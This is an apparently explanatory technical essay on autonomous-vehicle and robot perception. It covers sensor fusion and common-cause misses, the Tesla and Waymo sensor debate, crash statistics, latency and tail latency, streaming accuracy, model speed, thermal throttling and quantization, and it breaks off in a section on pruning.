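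Detection has a similar problem. In the earlier example, 99% of white patches of glare had no vehicle behind them, so a well-calibrated camera model gives "empty road" a probability of 99%. Suppose the radar then receives an echo that is 1,000 times as likely with an obstacle there as without one. The odds of an empty road fall from 99:1 to 99:1,000, which makes an obstacle 91% likely. But the camera's 99% came entirely from how rare obstacles are. If the fusion software already starts from a 99% probability that such roads are empty and treats the camera's 99% as additional evidence, it counts that rarity twice. It multiplies 99 by 99 before applying the radar evidence, and calculates that the road is 91% likely to be empty.

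### How much a second sensor helps

If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in a million. Some misses, however, have a shared cause. Let p be each sensor's miss rate and β the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both. The probability that both miss is then

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, P is about 1 in 20,000. This is 20 times better than one sensor but 50 times worse than the calculation for independent sensors. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so making both sensors ten times better improves P only about tenfold, not a hundredfold. More sensors help only if the shared cause does not reach them:

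| Sensors | All miss the obstacle |
|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1 million |
| Two, 5% of misses shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three, the same 5% shared by all | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three, the third unaffected by the shared cause | 1 in 20 million |

When two identical cameras face the sun, one misses far more than 5% of the objects the other misses. Different kinds of sensors can also fail from a shared cause, such as a cloud of spray, a common power supply, or a clock that gives both the wrong time. In intermediate fusion, they also rely on the same final network to process their combined features.

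A filter can remove the benefit of combining sensors altogether. When a car approaches a stopped vehicle at motorway speed, a radar with a filter like Ford's misses the vehicle every time, so detection depends on the camera alone.

The calculation also assumes that the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, which adds their false alarms together. If each sensor causes one false braking per 1,000 km, the car brakes unnecessarily every 500 km. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates independent false alarms but doubles a single sensor's miss rate, to about 1 in 500. A third independent sensor is most useful when the other two disagree. If the car brakes when any two of the three report an obstacle, it misses about 3 obstacles in a million and still has very few false alarms.

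### Removing or corrupting a sensor

Researchers test fused detectors by blanking or corrupting one sensor's data. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most objects and reports few false ones.

*MambaFusion* (2026) describes a camera-lidar detector trained partly on examples with a sensor blanked at random. It kept 85.2% of its normal mAP without camera data and 67.3% without lidar data. The paper attributes the difference to lidar's precise geometry and says the system preserves "essential safety margins". The safety claim goes beyond the evidence, since the test measured detection scores and not whether a car could still stop.

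*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found the same asymmetry in BEVFusion, a widely used detector that combines camera and lidar features. When the researchers obstructed the camera's view, clean lidar data largely compensated. Obstructing the lidar shortened the distance at which the system could detect objects, although clean camera images still helped.

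When one sensor fails, a fusion system can also do worse than the remaining sensor would alone. In 2023 Chongjian Ge and colleagues introduced MetaBEV, a detector designed to handle missing sensors. Without lidar, it beat the standard BEVFusion by 35.5 points on the nuScenes detection score. MetaBEV scored about 72 with both sensors and must have scored less without lidar, so BEVFusion cannot have scored much above 36. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scores 42.2 on clean images. BEVFusion's cameras were working, but its last network was trained to use lidar features and did poorly without them.

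*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) tested a less extreme failure by deleting lidar points on objects to simulate surfaces that reflect poorly. In the examples shown, BEVFusion struggled to detect objects where lidar points were missing, even though the camera images contained enough information for the paper's own system to find them. That system estimates how reliable each sensor is. *SB-BEVFusion* also reports large gains from a fusion module that can handle a missing or corrupted sensor.

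Newer detectors lose less accuracy on average. On the 2023 benchmark with 27 kinds of corruption, the light version of *DepthFusion* (2025) fell from about 69.8% to 63.1% mAP. Weather lowered its score by less than 3 points, so the other corruptions must have lowered it by more than the 6.7-point average. The benchmark also includes lost data and misaligned sensors, which can affect fusion itself. Another detector named *MambaFusion* (2025) did particularly well when camera and lidar timestamps no longer matched, so better design can reduce this weakness too.

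These experiments measure what happens when a model loses a sensor it was built to use, so they do not settle whether a car needs lidar. A model designed for cameras from the start, with better cameras and far more training data, might do much better than a fused model with its lidar switched off.

### What Tesla and Waymo fit

In 2016, Tesla announced that radar would become the primary sensor for its Autopilot driver assistance (Fortune, 2016). But it began removing radar from the Model 3 and Model Y by May 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022 (Electrek).

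Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, has eight exterior cameras that feed its driving software, according to Teslarati's *Tesla makes good on its Cybercab promise in just two weeks*. In November 2026, about 573 Cybercabs were on the road in Austin and Tesla had roughly 1,307 robotaxis in Texas, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Most of the Texas robotaxis were still modified Model Ys.

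Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. It also has microphones that listen for sirens. The Jaguar it replaces had 29 cameras, so Waymo has also been removing sensors, but it hasn't eliminated any type of sensor.

### The case for cameras alone

In an April 2021 post reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision* (2021), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He chose vision because it is much more precise, and concluded that improving it was better than fusing the two. In another post, reported by 42HOW (2021), he argued that cameras deliver far more bits per second than radar or lidar. He said radar would have to add enough useful signal to justify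 the complexity of integrating it, and that better vision software would outperform it. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, also held that the camera data had become so good that radar added little, according to InsideEVs.

This was a reasonable view of the coarse radars of the time. If engineers have to filter out stationary objects to prevent false braking, they pay for a sensor that doesn't help when the car needs it most.

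The argument from bit rate is weaker, because bit rate does not measure useful information. When glare saturates part of a camera image, that part still delivers as many bits, but they contain no information about the vehicle behind the glare. *Data fusion* (2021), a blog post replying to Musk, argues that engineers should weight measurements rather than drop half of them. Weighting answers Musk's question in principle, but only if the system knows how reliable each sensor is at that moment.

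Data volume is a stronger point for Tesla. Its customers had driven 16.7 billion miles with supervised Full Self-Driving by October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. Infobae's *En video* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 271 million driverless miles by June. A situation that occurs once per 100 million miles would have appeared about 167 times in Tesla's fleet and about three times in Waymo's. If the share of unfamiliar driving is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as in the earlier calculation, 60 times the data reduces it almost eightfold. Tesla gets this benefit only if it finds and uploads the right recordings. Supervised driving also provides less information about what happens after an error, because the driver usually takes over.

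Cheap vehicles make a large fleet possible. A Cybercab costs $29,990 before taxes and delivery fees, plus a compulsory subscription. Besides the price of the parts, extra sensors add installation work, wiring, weight and a higher risk of failure because there are more components, according to ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026).

Low cost can also be a safety argument for camera-only cars, because cheaper cars could replace more human driving. Suppose robotaxis with lidar prevent 95% of the serious crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and cheaper camera-only ones prevent 70%. The camera-only robotaxis would prevent more crashes in total if they replaced at least 1.4 times as many miles of human driving. The argument works only if camera-only cars are safer than human drivers.

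### The case for different kinds of sensor

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that each type of sensor contributes something the others lack. Cameras read signs and detect the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes in three dimensions, and radar measures speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, concedes that people can drive with their eyes alone, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. He considers cameras alone a reasonable choice for a system that assists a driver or roughly matches one. But he expects the safety of a system with weak sensing to stop improving "way too early". In one example he gives, a tree branch got caught in a Waymo car's wipers and blocked a camera, and the car used its other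 sensors to drive back to the depot.

Others in the industry agree. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, told TechRadar that rivals who often rely only on cameras quickly reach "90% performance", but that this is not enough without a driver. Sterling Anderson once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now chief product officer at General Motors. In October 2026 he criticised the removal of radar because radar measures relative speed directly and keeps working in dense fog, strong glare and dust, according to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* (2026). General Motors plans to combine cameras, radar and lidar in an automated driving system in 2028. All three companies, like Tesla, have invested in the approach they recommend.

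Lidar is probably most useful as a backup to the camera when the sun is low and the air is clear, because it supplies its own light and does not need contrast between a vehicle and the sky. It is a much poorer backup in fog, where it loses range just as the camera does. Radar keeps its range in fog but is weakest at detecting stopped vehicles. Combining sensors that work on different physical principles therefore reduces the share of misses they have in common, by an amount that depends on the weather.

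A supporter of camera-only driving can reply that a car should slow down when its cameras have a poor view, as a careful driver would. The car in the running example needs only 43 m to stop from 20 m/s. Slowing down would mean that many sensor limits cause delays instead of crashes, but the car has to detect that its view is impaired. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in poor visibility is about this ability.

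Both sides' arguments have changed since 2021, when IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that Musk objected to lidar because of its high cost. Waymo (2026) says that lidar has become much cheaper over five years, partly because more consumer cars carry it. Waymo's new cameras also have 17 megapixels and capture a wider range of brightness, so some of the improvement in its sensing comes from better cameras. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi’s biggest weather problem* (2026) reports that Tesla has fitted washers to the side cameras of some robotaxis in Austin. Washers deal with dirt, which is one thing that can impair several cameras at once, but not with glare.

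### What the crash rates show

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The company also says that after 200 million miles "the data is clear" and that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. But all of those miles come from cars with cameras, lidar and radar. They are strong evidence that this combination can work, but they include no direct comparison with cameras alone.

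Tesla's early results looked poor. By February 2026, its robotaxis had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles in Austin. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about four times the human rate, using Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers, and eight times if people crash every 500,000 miles.

Later figures look better. Tesla reported 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October 2026 without injuring anyone, and estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries over that distance. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that the company counts an injury only if the robotaxi made first contact. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain. At the same rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.33 injury collisions over those rainy miles, with a 72% chance of causing none. The record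 is therefore very weak evidence about safety in bad weather, where the choice of sensors should matter most.

The two companies also differ in many ways besides their sensors. Waymo uses detailed maps and a separate system that checks every planned movement. The companies serve different cities and roads, and Tesla does not let its Cybercabs drive late at night. In July 2026, Waymo published a post on why time and location matter when comparing such figures. Conditions also change within one company. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, notes that the share of supervised miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, which can raise the crash rate without any change to the cars.

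Tesla's removal of radar was closer to an experiment, because similar cars with and without radar were on the road at the same time. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Many of those cars had no radar, so radar was not the only source of false braking. However, complaints are a poor measure of how often false braking happens, and Tesla changed the software along with the sensors.

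A convincing test would hold everything else constant. One company would equip identical cars with all the sensors and randomly assign half to drive with cameras alone, using a model designed and trained for camera-only driving with as much effort as the other cars' model. Both groups would drive the same routes at the same times, with safety drivers. Crashes would be too rare to be the main measure. If one group had a serious crash every 5 million miles and the other every 10 million, each group would need to drive about 230 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly as far as Waymo's entire fleet had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

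It would be much quicker to measure how far away a camera-only system and a system with additional sensors each detect a stopped vehicle, and how often each brakes for nothing, in low sun, darkness, rain and fog. Researchers could start with recordings from cars that carry every sensor, so that both systems process the same approaches. Tests on a closed track would then show whether the differences change when the car actually brakes. If the camera-only system slowed down enough to avoid every obstacle in these conditions, without braking needlessly more often than the other system, that would be strong evidence for Tesla's position. If it repeatedly missed vehicles that the other system detected, more data of the same kind would probably not fix the problem.

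## Computing load and late decisions

Every additional sensor gives the car's computer more data to process. Detecting a stopped vehicle at 90 m helps only if the brakes act while there is still room to stop. Latency is the time from a change in the world to the system's response to it. At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 m during each 100 ms of latency. The car in the running example needs 75 m for braking alone, which leaves 15 m, or half a second, for the sensors, the computer and the brakes to respond.

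### Why crowded scenes take longer

Some of the computing load is the same for every scene, including the calculations inside most neural networks. The load from later steps grows with the number of objects the network finds, because the software has to track each one, predict its path and check the car's plan against that prediction. Comparing every pair of objects takes 28 comparisons for eight objects and 3,160 for eighty.

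The computation needed for prediction grows much faster than that if road users react to one another. Eight road users with five possible manoeuvres each have 5⁸ = 390,625 joint outcomes, and a ninth makes almost two million. At one microsecond per outcome, checking one plan against every joint outcome for eight road users would take 0.39 seconds, which is most of the time available.

Planning is harder still because sensors show only part of the situation. If a child might be standing behind a parked van, a complete plan has to cover every sequence of observations that could follow. With only two possible observations per step, twenty steps give about a million sequences. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best plan under partial observation is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer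 can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and unlimited time, and very probably no algorithm solves every case quickly. When the planner knows the exact state of the world, planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but traffic has an enormous number of them. Even if the planner considers only small plans, finding the best one is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*.

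These results are about finding the best plan in the worst case. A car needs only a good plan for the road ahead, so practical planners approximate. They look a few seconds ahead, compare a limited number of paths and predict most road users separately. If only three of the eight road users can reach the car's path, 125 joint outcomes remain. These shortcuts may cause the planner to miss a chain of events, such as a cyclist who swerves around a pothole and forces a van into the car's lane.

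*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) found that Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, both took longer to detect objects in lidar data when there were more objects. Apollo needed 116 ms per lidar scan on average, compared with 8 ms for detection in a camera image. When the team added objects or stray points to recorded scans, the average time rose by at most 11.5 ms, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels about 35 cm. This effect is small, but very crowded scenes were rare in the data. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in under 0.3% of nearly 300,000 scans.

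The computing time of other steps also depends on the scene. *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) reports that software that uses images to work out a vehicle's position takes longer when the surroundings contain more visual features.

### From the sensor to the brakes

*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a typical Autoware configuration. One chain of programs works out the car's position, with a deadline of 20 ms. Another detects and tracks objects every 100 ms. Both feed a planner, and a control program that runs every 30 ms turns the plan into commands.

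Timers add delay even when every program is fast. A scan that just misses the start of detection waits almost 100 ms, and a finished plan may wait another 30 ms for the control program. At 30 m/s, a vehicle can travel about 3.9 m during the two waits.

*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured the stages on a full-size vehicle running Autoware:

| Stage | Average | 99th percentile |
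|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 158 ms |
| Finding the car's position | 31 ms | 91 ms |
| Detecting and tracking objects | 281 ms | 521 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 267 ms |
| Total | 522 ms | 1,037 ms |

These times exclude sensor and brake delays. In the running example, the average time alone would use up the half second before the brakes received a command. With a delay of 1,037 ms, the car would hit the stopped vehicle at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), even if the brakes acted instantly.

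The slow total is probably too high because it adds the four stages' 99th percentiles, which is correct only if all four are slow at the same moment. For detection and tracking, the paper gives a maximum that is lower than the 99th percentile, so at least one of those two figures is wrong. The averages are more reliable, but they were measured on an older server processor, and newer computers should be faster.

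Passing messages between programs took 369 of the 522 ms. The paper proposes a faster way of sharing data in memory and estimates that it would save 232 ms on average, the time a vehicle takes to travel 7 m at 30 m/s. Most of that saving is projected, because the team replaced the communication in only one stage on the vehicle.

### Why the slowest runs matter most

Tail latency is the latency of the slowest runs, for example the slowest 1 in 1,000. A computer with a lower average latency can still be more dangerous if its tail latency is higher. Suppose one computer always takes 200 ms, while another takes 150 ms in 99 runs out of 100 and 1 second in the other. The second averages 158.5 ms. If the sensors and brakes need another 200 ms, a car with the first computer always stops within 90 m. A car with the second usually stops 1.5 m earlier, but in one approach out of 100 it hits the vehicle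 at 15.9 m/s (57 km/h).

If a computer processes ten images per second, the slowest 1 in 1,000 runs add up to 36 an hour. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for car computers, therefore scores safety-critical tasks by the time within which 99.9% of runs finish. A higher percentage would be stricter, but a test would then take weeks instead of about a day.

Slow runs are also more likely at dangerous moments. If 1% of scenes cause slow runs and hazards are ten times as common in those scenes as elsewhere, about 9% of hazards occur in scenes that cause slow runs. A busy junction stays busy for several seconds, so one slow run tends to follow another, much as glare can hide a vehicle in many images in a row. For this reason, Yano and Azumi want timing models to calculate the workload from the scene and use probabilities only for the remaining variation, such as variation caused by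 the hardware.

The harm from a late result depends on the task. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) argues that the slowest computing runs often determine whether a racing car stays stable, and that control tends to fail abruptly as delay grows. It illustrates this with a conceptual diagram, not measurements. The running example has a similar threshold, since half a second of extra delay turns a safe stop into a crash.

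### Streaming accuracy

An image is out of date by the time a slow model has processed it. Apollo took 116 ms to process each lidar scan, but the test recordings contained 20 scans per second, or one every 50 ms. Apollo therefore processes only the newest scan, and it discarded 53% of the scans. If it had processed every scan in order, after ten seconds it would have been working on data nearly six seconds old. Even when Apollo skips scans, the car may act on data about 280 ms old, because a scan can wait 50 ms, processing takes 116 ms, and the result stays in use for another 116 ms until the next one replaces it.

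Ordinary tests compare a model's answer with the image it was given, however long the answer took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed comparing the answer with the state of the world when the answer arrives. Its measure, streaming accuracy, takes the latest answer the system finished before each frame of a video and compares it with the true state of the scene at that frame, using the task's usual metric.

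In 700 ms, the distance between the car in the running example and the stopped vehicle falls from 90 m to 69 m. The vehicle now looks bigger, so a box drawn around it in the old image covers only 59% of the area it should. A pedestrian crossing the road at 1.5 m/s would have walked completely out of a box drawn around them in that image.

Li and colleagues tested object detectors on city driving videos with 30 frames per second. Their most accurate detector scored 38.0 in the ordinary test but needed 701 ms per image. The streaming scores favoured a different model:

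| Detector | Time per image | Streaming score |
|---|---|---|
| Large, full resolution | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| Small, one-fifth resolution | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium, half resolution | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, waiting for fresh frames | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, also forecasting movement | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Medium, three-quarter resolution, waiting and forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The small detector keeps up with the video but misses most distant objects. The medium one does best, although it can't process every frame.

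Waiting for the next frame can help because the newest one may already be old. If a detector takes 50 ms and a frame arrives every 33 ms, the first result is ready when the newest frame is 17 ms old. The detector can start on that frame at once or wait 17 ms for the next one. If it waits, its next result arrives 17 ms later than it otherwise would, but is based on a frame captured 33 ms later.

Forecasting helps more. The software estimates how each object is moving and shifts its bounding box to where the object should be now. This makes up for part of the delay, so a slower, more accurate detector becomes the best choice.

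These scores come from a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) released in 2017. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) notes that the task becomes much easier for a detector that finishes each image before the next one arrives, so faster chips make larger models more competitive. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) reports that the best choice also depends on the surroundings, and presents a method that changes settings while the system is running. Streaming accuracy is an average over many frames, so a detector that is a second late once in 100 runs loses little of its score. Developers therefore also need to measure tail latency.

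### The latency of vision-language-action models

Many of the newest driving models are much slower than the ones they might replace. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed a range of them on a workstation GPU with no other work to do. These are some of the results, with the models' scores on recorded drives:

| Model | Time per plan | Distance at 30 m/s | Score out of 100 |
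|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 69 ms | 2 m | 84.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 85 ms | 3 m | 88.1 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 ms | 15 m | 90.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 513 ms | 15 m | 90.4 |
| DriveVA | 947 ms | 28 m | 91.2 |
| AutoVLA | 1,249 ms | 37 m | 89.4 |
| Curious-VLA | 4,067 ms | 122 m | 89.8 |

The first two are conventional driving networks. The others are vision-language-action models or world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop. DriveVA scores 3.1 points higher than DiffusionDrive but takes 11 times as long, and the score does not reflect the extra time.

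Huang and colleagues then tested five models on a real vehicle at up to 4 m/s, on a 143 m route with one right turn. They required a plan within 1.2 seconds of the camera image. DriveVA took 1.03 seconds to calculate a plan on board, but preparing images, waiting for the next frame and publishing the plan brought the typical total to 1.50 seconds. DriveVA completed none of its five trips. LTF, which had the lowest score in the table, completed all five, and DriveVLA-W0 completed four.

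ReCogDrive also failed all five trips, but it missed the deadline by only 4 ms, so latency probably wasn't the reason. The experiment used one vehicle and one short route, so it mainly shows that a ranking based on recorded drives can be misleading.

Models for robot arms are faster. Huang and colleagues measured times from 27.5 ms for Octo-small to 385 ms for π0, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 ms on a high-end gaming GPU. Developers can also make a model smaller, which may be the only option for cars already on the road, such as Teslas with an older computer.

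### Heat, shared chips and lost connections

A chip that gets too hot reduces its own speed, which engineers call throttling. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a language model continuously on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer used in robots and vehicles, in a chamber at 48 °C. The first lasting cut in GPU speed was only 6.7% and came after 22 minutes, when the chip had reached 98.6 °C. But from 45 minutes on, the model took 2.4 times the reference time to begin an answer, a delay that a 20-minute test would have missed.

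The chip's general-purpose processor (CPU) shares cooling with the GPU, and it warmed by 0.86 °C for every degree the GPU warmed. A demanding AI model can therefore slow control software running on a different part of the chip. The chamber's temperature was realistic, since Lu and colleagues cite 61 to 80 °C in car boots in direct sun.

Good cooling or a more efficient chip can prevent throttling. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a vision-language model on its CPU began to throttle after about 15 minutes and lost 24% of its speed. When the model ran on a separate AI accelerator, the same computer stayed below 56 °C and lost no speed. A Jetson in the same study never exceeded 65 °C.

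Programs that share a chip also slow each other down. *Offload or Overload* (2026) ran a robot policy, π0.5, on the same GPU as a mapping program. The policy took 75% longer when the two programs took turns and 230% longer when both ran at once without limits. Reserving 90% of the GPU for the policy made the mapping program take 261% longer, because it could not use the reserved part even when that part was idle.

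Sharing memory can by itself cause delays. *Ripple* (2026) found that a CPU's average memory access time rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds while the GPU was using the same memory. Calculations that needed no memory access did not slow down. Laboratory measurements may therefore not apply on board. Huang and colleagues used the same type of GPU in both places, but the calculation times of three of their five models differed by more than 10% between the two.

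A robot can also send its images to a powerful remote computer, as *SmolVLA* (2025) proposes for low-power robots. The delay then depends on the network. *Offload or Overload* replayed robot traffic of about 50 megabits per second over Wi-Fi and found that it increased the delay for another device, even on a network set up for low latency. If the connection fails, a robot with half a second of stored actions can continue for that long before it has to stop or use a simpler model on board.

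### Deadlines, priorities and fallback results

The time a system can take depends on speed. For speed v, deceleration a and an obstacle detected at distance D, the earlier stopping-distance formula gives a longest safe delay of

t = D/v − v/2a

With D = 90 m and a = 6 m/s², this gives:

| Speed | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 2.83 s |
| 28 m/s | 0.88 s |
| 30 m/s | 0.50 s |
| 32 m/s | 0.15 s |

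Slowing from 30 to 28 m/s gains 0.38 seconds, more than most software improvements could. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses speed-dependent deadlines to save energy. The computer works more slowly when the deadline is long, which reduced energy use by up to 46% compared with fixed deadlines.

Running urgent programs first can also shorten delays. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) tested schedules such as always running the program with the nearest deadline. In a simulated version of Autoware, this cut the worst time from lidar to collision check by 63%, to under 25 ms. The default schedule had already met the benchmark's 100 ms deadline, so the benchmark was much easier than the vehicle that averaged 522 ms. Scheduling also cannot add computing capacity, so if detection alone takes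 116 ms and a scan arrives every 100 ms, some scans will go unprocessed.

An overloaded system can drop some of its work. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) reports that dropping late tasks greatly reduced latency in a competing scheduler. The paper's own scheduler kept latency steady in the slowest 1% of runs without dropping anything. It is difficult to know which work is unimportant. A parked car behind the vehicle needs few updates, but software may not recognise a half-hidden child as important until it has done the processing it was about to skip. Pham and colleagues found that losing lidar scans made the predicted paths of other road users deviate significantly.

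A lighter model can replace the normal one when time or cooling runs short. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) simulated a robot that switches to lighter models as its chip warms up. Switching based on temperature prevented throttling, but switching based on latency alone did not. When the deadline had 25% to spare, however, switching based on latency gave more accurate results on time, because the lighter models were fast enough even on a throttled chip.

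If no new result arrives in time, the system needs a fallback, and repeating the last command is a poor one. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the driving model SimLingo had a 500 ms deadline, and the car repeated its last command whenever a plan was late. It collided on 80 to 90% of routes. In another test, they froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time while the model kept planning with fresh data on the car's speed and position, and the collision rate stayed close to normal. A car can evidently follow a road for a moment from an old image if it corrects its own movement, but an old image will not show a vehicle that has just stopped.

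Yano and Azumi conclude that developers cannot rule out missed deadlines on current driving computers. They want the system to detect during a calculation that the result will be late, and to have an independent emergency stop. Warning the driver instead would not be enough, because people need several seconds to take over.

### Moving while the model computes

Many systems separate slow planning from fast control. A large model produces a path every second or so, and a simple controller steers along it up to 100 times per second, using fresh measurements of position and speed. On Huang and colleagues' vehicle, LTF completed all six trips in which its plans reached the controller 0.5 or 1 second late. A safety driver had to take over on both trips with 2 seconds of added delay.

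This tolerance depends on low speed. With one second of added delay, the plans were typically 2.3 seconds old. In that time a car travels 9 m at 4 m/s but 70 m at 30 m/s. The fast controller also does not interpret the scene. It can keep the car on the planned path, but unless another fast program checks for obstacles, the car will follow that path into a vehicle that has just pulled out.

Robot arms use a similar arrangement. Most vision-language-action models produce a chunk, a short series of actions, in each calculation. In the simplest method, the robot carries out a chunk, stops, and waits for the next. If a chunk lasts half a second, a model that takes 385 ms to compute each chunk leaves the robot idle 43% of the time, and one that takes 80 ms leaves it idle 14%.

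To avoid the pauses, the robot can carry out one chunk while the model calculates the next. But the new chunk is based on an old observation, so it may not fit the arm's current position. Switching to it directly causes jerky movements, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) fixes the actions that the robot will carry out during the calculation and has the model generate the rest to match. *VLASH* (2025) calculates where the arm will be when the new chunk begins and plans from there. Neither method can account for someone moving the cup in the meantime.

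*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind lose much of their performance when latency is high. In an example from the paper that helps explain why, the robot carries out eight actions per chunk, and a calculation takes as long as four actions. The model starts from the observation at step 5, and its new actions run from step 9 to step 16, so the last of them relies on an observation 11 steps old.

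Smooth movement can make a robot's slow reaction hard to notice. In the same example, the model's next observation comes at step 13, and the resulting actions begin at step 17. If someone moves the cup just after step 5, the robot does not respond for 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds at 20 steps per second. Starting calculations more often would shorten this delay but use more computing power and produce more heat.

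## Fitting models to limited hardware

Engineers often have to shrink a model trained in a data centre before a small computer can run it fast enough, or at all. A car, robot, phone or portable medical scanner may have one or two chips, a few gigabytes of memory and little room for a fan. A model with 7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) tested a board sized for a drone, which has about 5.6 GB of memory available.

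Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, can be an even tighter limit. A language model that writes one word at a time has to read nearly all its weights for each word. At 100 GB per second, reading 14 GB takes 140 ms, so the model cannot write more than about seven words per second, however fast the chip computes. Moving data also drains the battery and heats the chip.

### Quantization

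Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In the simplest method, software divides the range of the numbers into equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest one. With b bits, the size of a step is

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Over a range of −4 to 4, 8 bits give 256 levels about 0.03 apart, and 4 bits give 16 levels about 0.53 apart:

| Original weight | With 8 bits | With 4 bits |
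|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

With 4 bits, two different weights become the same number. This rounding affects a model's outputs less than the table suggests, because each output is a sum of many products and the rounding errors partly cancel. If the weights are spread evenly over the range and the errors are independent, the typical error of such a sum is 0.4% of its typical size with 8 bits and 6.7% with 4.

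One unusually large weight can make the rounding of all the others less precise. If the other weights range from −4 to 4, a weight of 40 extends the upper limit to 40 and increases the 8-bit step from 0.03 to 0.17. Most methods therefore give each small group of weights, often 128 of them, its own range. Storing one 16-bit scale per group of 128 adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

Some methods also quantize activations, the values the model calculates from each input. Engineers have to estimate the range of these values from a calibration set of typical inputs. If that set has no images with glare, a very bright image may produce values outside the range, and the chip cuts those values off at the limit. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on installing models on Qualcomm chips, warns that accuracy can fall severely when the calibration data differ from real inputs.

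Reducing a model to fewer bits reliably saves memory but may not make it run faster. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) reduced the robot policy π0.5 to 4 bits, which cut its peak memory use from 7.0 GiB to between 3.0 and 3.5 GiB. It then ran slower on a data-centre GPU, and some 4-bit models ran up to 1.9 times slower on the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots. Some 4-bit versions ran 4 to 14% faster, but only on a third chip, the L4.

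Many programs convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. This extra work is worthwhile when a chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, but π0.5 processes its images and instruction in one large pass that is limited by arithmetic. The part of the model that is limited by memory stayed at 16 bits. Most 4-bit versions also used more energy per calculation on the data-centre GPU, so quantization can't be relied on to cool an overheating chip.

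### Pruning, distillation and smaller images

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, for example by setting the smallest ones to zero. The pruned model runs faster only on chips that can skip the zeros. Removing whole layers saves time on almost any chip but is less selective.

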